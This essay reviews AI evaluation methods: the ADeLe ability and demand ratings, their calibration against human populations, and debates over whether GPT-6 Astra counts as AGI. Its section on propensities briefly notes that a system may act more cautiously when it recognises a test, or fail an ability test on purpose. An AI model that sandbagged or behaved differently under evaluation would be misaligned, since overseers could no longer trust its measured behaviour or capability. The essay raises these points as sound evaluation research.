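They measured the predictor's accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. If the predictor gave chances of 90% and 60% to two solved items, and 70% and 20% to two failed ones, three of the four possible pairs would be in the right order, so the AUROC would be 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every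 item also gives 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish between items.

The predictor based on ratings had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new items from tasks it had seen in training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict success from the text of the question. It did about as well on known tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. A predictor based on the average meaning of the words in the question scored 0.74 on new tasks. On new benchmarks, both of these predictors fell much further than the ratings-based one. Training the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the ratings-based one took about four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time to produce the ratings.

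The predicted chances of success were accurate as well as correctly ordered. They differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on known tasks and about four on new benchmarks.

It is less clear how much of this success requires 18 separate demands. The supplement includes results for simpler sets of ratings:

| Ratings used | Known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
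|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Overall difficulty and type of thinking | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Overall difficulty only | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The types of thinking come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals that runs from remembering facts to evaluating ideas. For the "overall difficulty" row, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, where prediction matters most, this rating alone scored 0.70, and all 19 ratings together scored 0.75. The full set can also suggest *why* a model will fail, but the difficulty rating provided over half of the full set's advantage over guessing.

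These predictors also don't use the ability profiles, because they learn directly from each model's record. Zhou and colleagues tested the profiles separately with a formula that needs no training. It subtracts each demand level from the matching ability, turns each difference into a chance of success and averages the chances, giving extra weight to low ones. The best version scored 0.76, and its predicted chances were off by about 11 percentage points on average. The test used the same items that had produced the ability scores, so the formula could be less accurate on new items. The profiles are easy to interpret and have some predictive power, but the stronger predictions come from the ratings and the extra training.

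Even in the original data, models unexpectedly did no worse at higher levels of spatial reasoning on items where it was the dominant demand. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of items in the collection that require much spatial reasoning. The spatial scores mean little until the collection has more of these items.

### How many people can solve a level 4 item?

We can compare a model's logic with its knowledge of chemistry only if level 4 means something similar on both scales. Zhou and colleagues tried to ensure this with a rule of thumb. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using education statistics and how specialised the questions were, they judged that about one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer a question at a given level. They then applied the same rule to the other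 demands, so about one person in 1,000 should be able to solve a level 4 item. They did not test this on people, and left a proper calibration to future work.

Peter Romero and his co-authors attempt that calibration in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They define the level of an item by the share of the world's population that would solve it:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

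With a base B of 10, an item that one person in 10 solves has level 1, and an item that one in 1,000 solves has level 3. The base can differ between abilities. With a base of 5, the item that one person in 1,000 solves would have level 4.3. Until researchers know the bases, scores of 4 in logic and 4 in chemistry could correspond to very different positions among people.

The data came from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the open reasoning test ICAR, the health study UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, which researchers built to study language models. All five sources are public, but their results cover particular groups, such as 15-year-olds in certain countries, rather than the whole world. Romero and his co-authors ask a language model to estimate how the results would differ for the whole world. The prompt includes the question, its correct answer, the share of test-takers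 who solved it, and descriptions of the test-takers and the target population. The model has to account for factors including the world's age distribution, access to schooling, how much adults forget, cognitive decline and language.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* validates its estimates by prompting for a full sample's success rate given one subgroup's rate, then comparing the answer with the real figure. With the best prompts, errors were low and the items mostly stayed in the same order. After fitting a separate base for each ability, the paper also finds that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

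The validation only tested predicting the results of all students from those of one group. The predictions that matter cover all adults and children on Earth, which is harder, and there is no sample of the whole world to check them against. The language model may also have seen the published results of these tests in training. School tests contain few, if any, questions that only one person in 100,000 can answer, so the highest levels are extrapolated from easier questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which worked with some of the same data, judged the extrapolation to all of humanity "too fragile for now" and did not use it.

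### Is level 4 twice level 2?

Zhou and colleagues claim that their levels form a ratio scale, so an item at level 6 has twice the demand of an item at level 3. They argue that level 0 is a true zero because an item at that level has no demand. They also suggest that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success.

The fitted curves don't have this second property. If a model has an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, doubling the level from 1 to 2 lowers its log odds from 3.3 to 2.3, whereas halving them would give 1.65. Each additional level subtracts the same amount from the log odds, as on an interval scale. Doubling the level halves the log odds only when the starting level is a third of the model's ability.

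The zero is also less certain than it seems. Besides its own formula, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* gives one for the original ADeLe levels that adds half a level, while the rule of thumb in the Nature paper adds a whole one. With a base of 10, the three versions give:

| Share who succeed | Rule of thumb | Original formula | Recalibrated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
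| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Ratio of the two levels | 1.67 | 1.8 | 2 |

The second item is two levels harder in all three versions, but twice as hard in only some of them. The recalibrated formula is the strongest candidate for a ratio scale, since its zero is the point where everyone succeeds, and changing the base only multiplies every level by a constant. But it measures how rare success is among people. If schools improved and more people could solve an item, its level would fall although the item had not changed.

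Most uses don't depend much on the claim. Predicting success requires only that higher levels be harder, and saying that a model can handle undergraduate chemistry but not graduate chemistry doesn't require ratios between levels.

### Scores above the top level

The rubrics stop at 5+, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good items at that level. Several models nevertheless have ability scores above 5, which come from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. The extension depends on an imaginary data point, or *anchor*, which assumes 0% success at level 20 and has as much weight in the fit as all the real data together.

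The anchor hardly matters for a model whose success rate falls from nearly 100% at level 1 to 30% at level 5, because the curve is already falling toward zero. It matters a lot for a strong model. If a model solves 90% of the items at every level from 1 to 5, a least-squares fit with the anchor at level 20 gives it an ability of about 9.5. Moving the anchor to level 10 would lower its ability to about 6.5, even though its answers were the same. Zhou and colleagues consider level 20 plausible given how demanding the top levels are, but no data bear on the choice.

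This affects the most extensive follow-up, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which plots the abilities of 21 language models against their release dates. It finds nearly straight-line progress in almost every group of abilities, with no sign of a plateau. The best models are now above level 5 on all of them. For volume, level 5 means at least 16 hours of work for a competent person. A straight line on this scale means that the length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, as METR also found with its time horizons.

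The lab added a human comparison using 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds. It defined a hypothetical student who solves every question that at least 20% of real students solve and fails the rest, then calculated that student's abilities the same way as a model's. Language models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities that could be compared. The comparison is approximate because no real student is so consistent, but the models have since moved far enough ahead that a more realistic student would probably not change the conclusion.

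The trends above level 5 are much less certain. The lab warns that the strongest models' scores on this collection depend on how reliably they answer questions far below their limits. A small change in that reliability, perhaps due to a few wrong answer keys, can change the extrapolated score a lot. The follow-up also includes no Claude models, so it may underestimate the best available ability at some dates.

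The 15 models in the original study all date from early 2025 or before, and the strongest already solved 84% of the items. The leading models of late 2026 would presumably solve nearly all the items with correct answer keys, so the anchor would determine most of their curves. The collection of items can saturate like any other benchmark, although Zhou and colleagues say that their scales do not. One can add a level 6 or 7 to the scales without changing the levels below, but the new levels can't measure anything until someone writes harder items.

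The items are also text-only, with answers that a grader can mark as right or wrong. A model that uses software or works with people for days needs abilities that the 18 rubrics do not cover, and its results also depend on its harness. Zhou and colleagues invite others to write rubrics for images, robotics and agents. The old ratings would still be valid, but new rubrics could change which items count towards an existing ability, because an item is excluded if it has a higher level on another demand.

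### From abilities to propensities

A *propensity* is what a system tends to do, such as taking risks or deferring to the user. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the rubrics to propensities and values, and predicting whether a response is safe or fair as well as correct. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author who admits to being "likely somewhat biased" about the method calls this extension particularly exciting. The co-author expects it to be useful for testing whether AI systems are aligned with their developers' intentions and whether people can keep the systems under control.

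For example, a tester could rate how strongly each situation tempts a system to take a risk, then find the level of temptation at which the system takes the risk half the time. That level could predict behaviour in new situations better than the percentage of risky choices on one benchmark, which depends on how tempting the benchmark's situations are.

The ability curve will not fit every propensity, however, because it assumes that having more of an ability never hurts. A system can be too cautious for one task and too reckless for another, so predicting success from caution would require a curve that rises to a peak and then falls, with a different peak for each situation. Propensity ratings would also be harder to check, because a system that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere. A system can also fail an ability test on purpose, but it can't solve a hard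 problem just by wanting to look capable.

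## Competing verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, the company's president, considered it AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman said in an interview. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X.

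Huang had made the same claim in March. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang's standard then was whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company. If AI met that standard in March, AGI did not arrive with Astra in September. Huang would need a different standard to support the second claim, and he did not give one.

Both men's companies benefit from such claims. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang credited training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

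### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. So it assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed.

Astra has direct results on many benchmarks. It achieved near-perfect scores on FrontierMath and, with OpenAI's harness, on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

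The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for two older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A system passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. The inference from earlier models to Astra is fairly safe for the imitation game, because Astra can probably hold a conversation at least as well as its predecessors. It is weaker for the Lovelace Test, which depends on what the designers understand about one particular system.

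The AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some of the proposals would be hard to apply to it. The Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra could attempt this only through a robot, so the result would depend on the robot as well as the model.

The comparison also separates Astra's achievements from those of other OpenAI systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model found the proof, so the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but not of what Astra can do. The evidence about Astra is that it put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

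The AGI Society concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". This was already true in 2020, when a survey at its conference reviewed proposals ranging from psychometric tests to Nilsson's Employment Test, which is based on whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

One of the tests in the comparison began as a bet between Marcus, a sceptic about generative AI, and Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In late 2024 they bet at odds of 10 to 1 on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Marcus divides the bet's ten tasks into four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need an expert and four at the limit of human ability. The first task involves watching a new film without reading reviews. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-calibre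 books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

They count success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Only six are ordinary or expert tasks, so a system would also have to pass at least two of the four at the limit of human ability. Because hardly any person could meet this standard, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. It also points out that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

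In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He wrote that the robustness of its new abilities mattered most, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. If that was right, the difficulty of the last four does not explain the failure, because ordinary adults can do four of the others. But he wrote this within hours of the release, while asking to see Astra attempt the tasks, so it is not a test result. When Huang made his claim, Marcus replied that it came with "no evidence and no definitions".

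Forrester, a consultancy, published a definition of AGI in 2025 and concludes that Astra is "competent AGI", the first of the definition's four stages. Forrester credits Astra with building its own tools and with learning within a single session, though not between sessions. The first stage requires only that a system work effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision, and many researchers would call such a system narrow.

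### Auditing the definitions

People can agree about what Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed three researchers who use the term differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges by breadth, and thinks AGI arrived years before Astra because early language models could already attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach looks for efficiency and says a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says he could do everything it does, though more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark.

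An essay published by Huxiu argues that the disagreement is evidence against AGI, since a system that had crossed the threshold would end the debate. This doesn't follow, because Agüera y Arcas and Bach would disagree about any system that was broad but learned inefficiently, however capable it became.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines how well each kind of definition could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. The audit uses five criteria:

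- **Test:** Could independent evaluators agree on whether a system meets the definition?
- **Breadth:** Does the definition require success across areas fixed in advance, or in conditions the system was not prepared for?
- **Autonomy:** Does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
- **Comparison:** Does it specify the people or the standard that the system has to match?
- **Stability:** Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

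Aguilera Briones rates one example of each kind of definition as high, partial or low on these criteria. The last column applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it does not cover Astra.

| What counts as AGI | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
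|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Doing most paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Reaching a level on a scale | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Matching the human ability profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
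| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No single threshold exists | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

The only definition that supports the claim is also the weakest on these criteria, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks after seeing the results. The phrase "well-educated adult" adds to the confusion because it is also the standard for the AGI Score, which requires a system to match such an adult in every domain, including memory.

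One person chose and rated the definitions, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. Astra's results also cast doubt on the rating for learning efficiency. The audit based it on the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and Astra's results on the newer games have made that evidence out of date. Yet according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence for AGI was not there yet. Evaluators can agree on an ARC score, but if even a perfect score does not establish AGI, the benchmark is not the test that the first criterion requires.

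A separate part of the audit records who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not rate these answers, since a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it. The example for the definition based on paid work is OpenAI's charter. OpenAI has a financial interest in the verdict and can revise the definition internally, and no outside body certifies the result. Google DeepMind wrote the scale of levels and has an interest in where its systems fall on it. The theory behind the ability profile comes from independent psychologists, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt and weight the tests. ARC Prize discloses its incentives and publishes each revision, but it controls the tasks. The definition based on outperforming people has no single author to audit, and there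 is nothing to certify under the position that no threshold exists.

These questions had commercial consequences for OpenAI. Under its 2019 partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI could at first declare AGI alone. From October 2025 an independent panel had to verify the declaration, and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until AGI. In April 2026 the companies made the licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. By September, Brockman could therefore call Astra AGI with much less effect on the contract.

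### Where Astra falls on the Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the scale of levels in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They separate how many kinds of task a system can do (breadth) from how well it does them (depth), and they grade its autonomy separately. Musser gives a simple illustration of why breadth and depth differ: pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The levels of depth are:

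| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system has to reach a level on only one kind of task, while a general system has to reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. They thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI", and that no public system had reached it.

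Astra is at least Emerging. It is probably well above Competent in research mathematics, and in ARC-AGI-3 it usually needed fewer actions than the median successful player, though ARC Prize did not select those players for skill. But in Epoch AI's trial of everyday research tasks, Epoch would have rejected or revised all of Astra's work, which suggests it is below Competent at that kind of work.

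Competent AGI requires matching the median skilled adult on *most* tasks, and nobody appears to have compared Astra with skilled adults on a representative set. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench can't show whether Astra meets that standard until someone reports how skilled people do on the same items. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't show this either, because it compares models with one another. The evidence therefore establishes that Astra is Emerging AGI, but not whether it is Competent AGI. The human baselines that Burnell and colleagues propose would supply much of the missing comparison, although they would come from a broad sample of adults rather than from people skilled at each task.

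### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue for asking how generally and reliably a model performs rather than whether it is intelligent. As evidence against intelligence tests, they show that models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't follow the same pattern as users' preferences or results on practical tasks such as answering coding questions.

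They identify three assumptions behind such tests. *Generality* is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, *stability* that a fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and *realism* that a real property called intelligence explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only the first, which they define as

generality = average performance over all tasks, weighted by how likely each task is

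This measure requires a weight for each benchmark but doesn't assume a hidden property. With equal weights, Astra's average on the seven benchmarks above is 64%, using the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. For someone whose work resembles only AutomationBench, it is 41%. The measure is a version of the weighted average that Hernández-Orallo uses for task performance, and it has no threshold for AGI.

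Dhar and colleagues themselves argue that an average is not enough. If one system fails only trivial tasks and another fails only the hardest ones, they can have the same average, but they would do very differently on a harder set. A tester should therefore plot the success rate against difficulty and measure how widely a system's successes are spread:

spread² = sum over difficulties of (difficulty − centre)² × success rate

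generality = 1 / spread

The centre is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. For a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral. Dhar and colleagues conclude that every sound evaluation must recover this second kind of generality, and that realism adds nothing to it.

The formula has a serious flaw. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 1, another solves everything up to difficulty 10, and neither solves anything harder. The first has a generality of 3.46 and the second only 0.11, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. A measure of how abruptly success falls off as difficulty rises, such as the slope in item response theory, would give both systems the same score. The tester would then separately report the highest difficulty each system can solve, as a measure of its ability.

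Dhar and colleagues' case against realism uses three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that each robot has an "athletic intelligence", which the paper represents as a list of numbers from which one can work out the robot's performance in every sport. The authors say that no finite list could do this, because the sports make incompatible demands. But a list of the robot's scores in the three sports would do it exactly, so realism in this sense is trivially true. The claim worth testing is that a *short* list of abilities predicts performance on many tasks, including new ones.

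Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on many tasks gives stronger guarantees. With n tasks of m questions each, they say the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But an earlier step in their proof has two separate error terms, one proportional to 1/√m for the limited number of questions and one proportional to 1/√n for the limited number of tasks. For ten tasks of 1,000 questions each, ignoring constants, the final formula gives 0.01, while the two terms add up to about 0.35. Nearly all of this comes from having only ten tasks, so adding questions to the same tasks would hardly help. The proof also assumes that testers draw tasks at random from everything people might ask for, whereas benchmark designers choose them.

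Dhar and colleagues anticipate the objection that intelligence is real. They answer that scores can correlate because tasks make overlapping demands, as Thomson suggested for people, so by Occam's razor evaluators need not assume a single underlying capacity. Evaluators can accept this and still need the concept of abilities, since Zhou and colleagues used ratings of such demands to predict success on new benchmarks. An employer considering Astra for a job that no benchmark covers has to make a similar prediction, and needs to know what the job has in common with the tasks Astra has already done.
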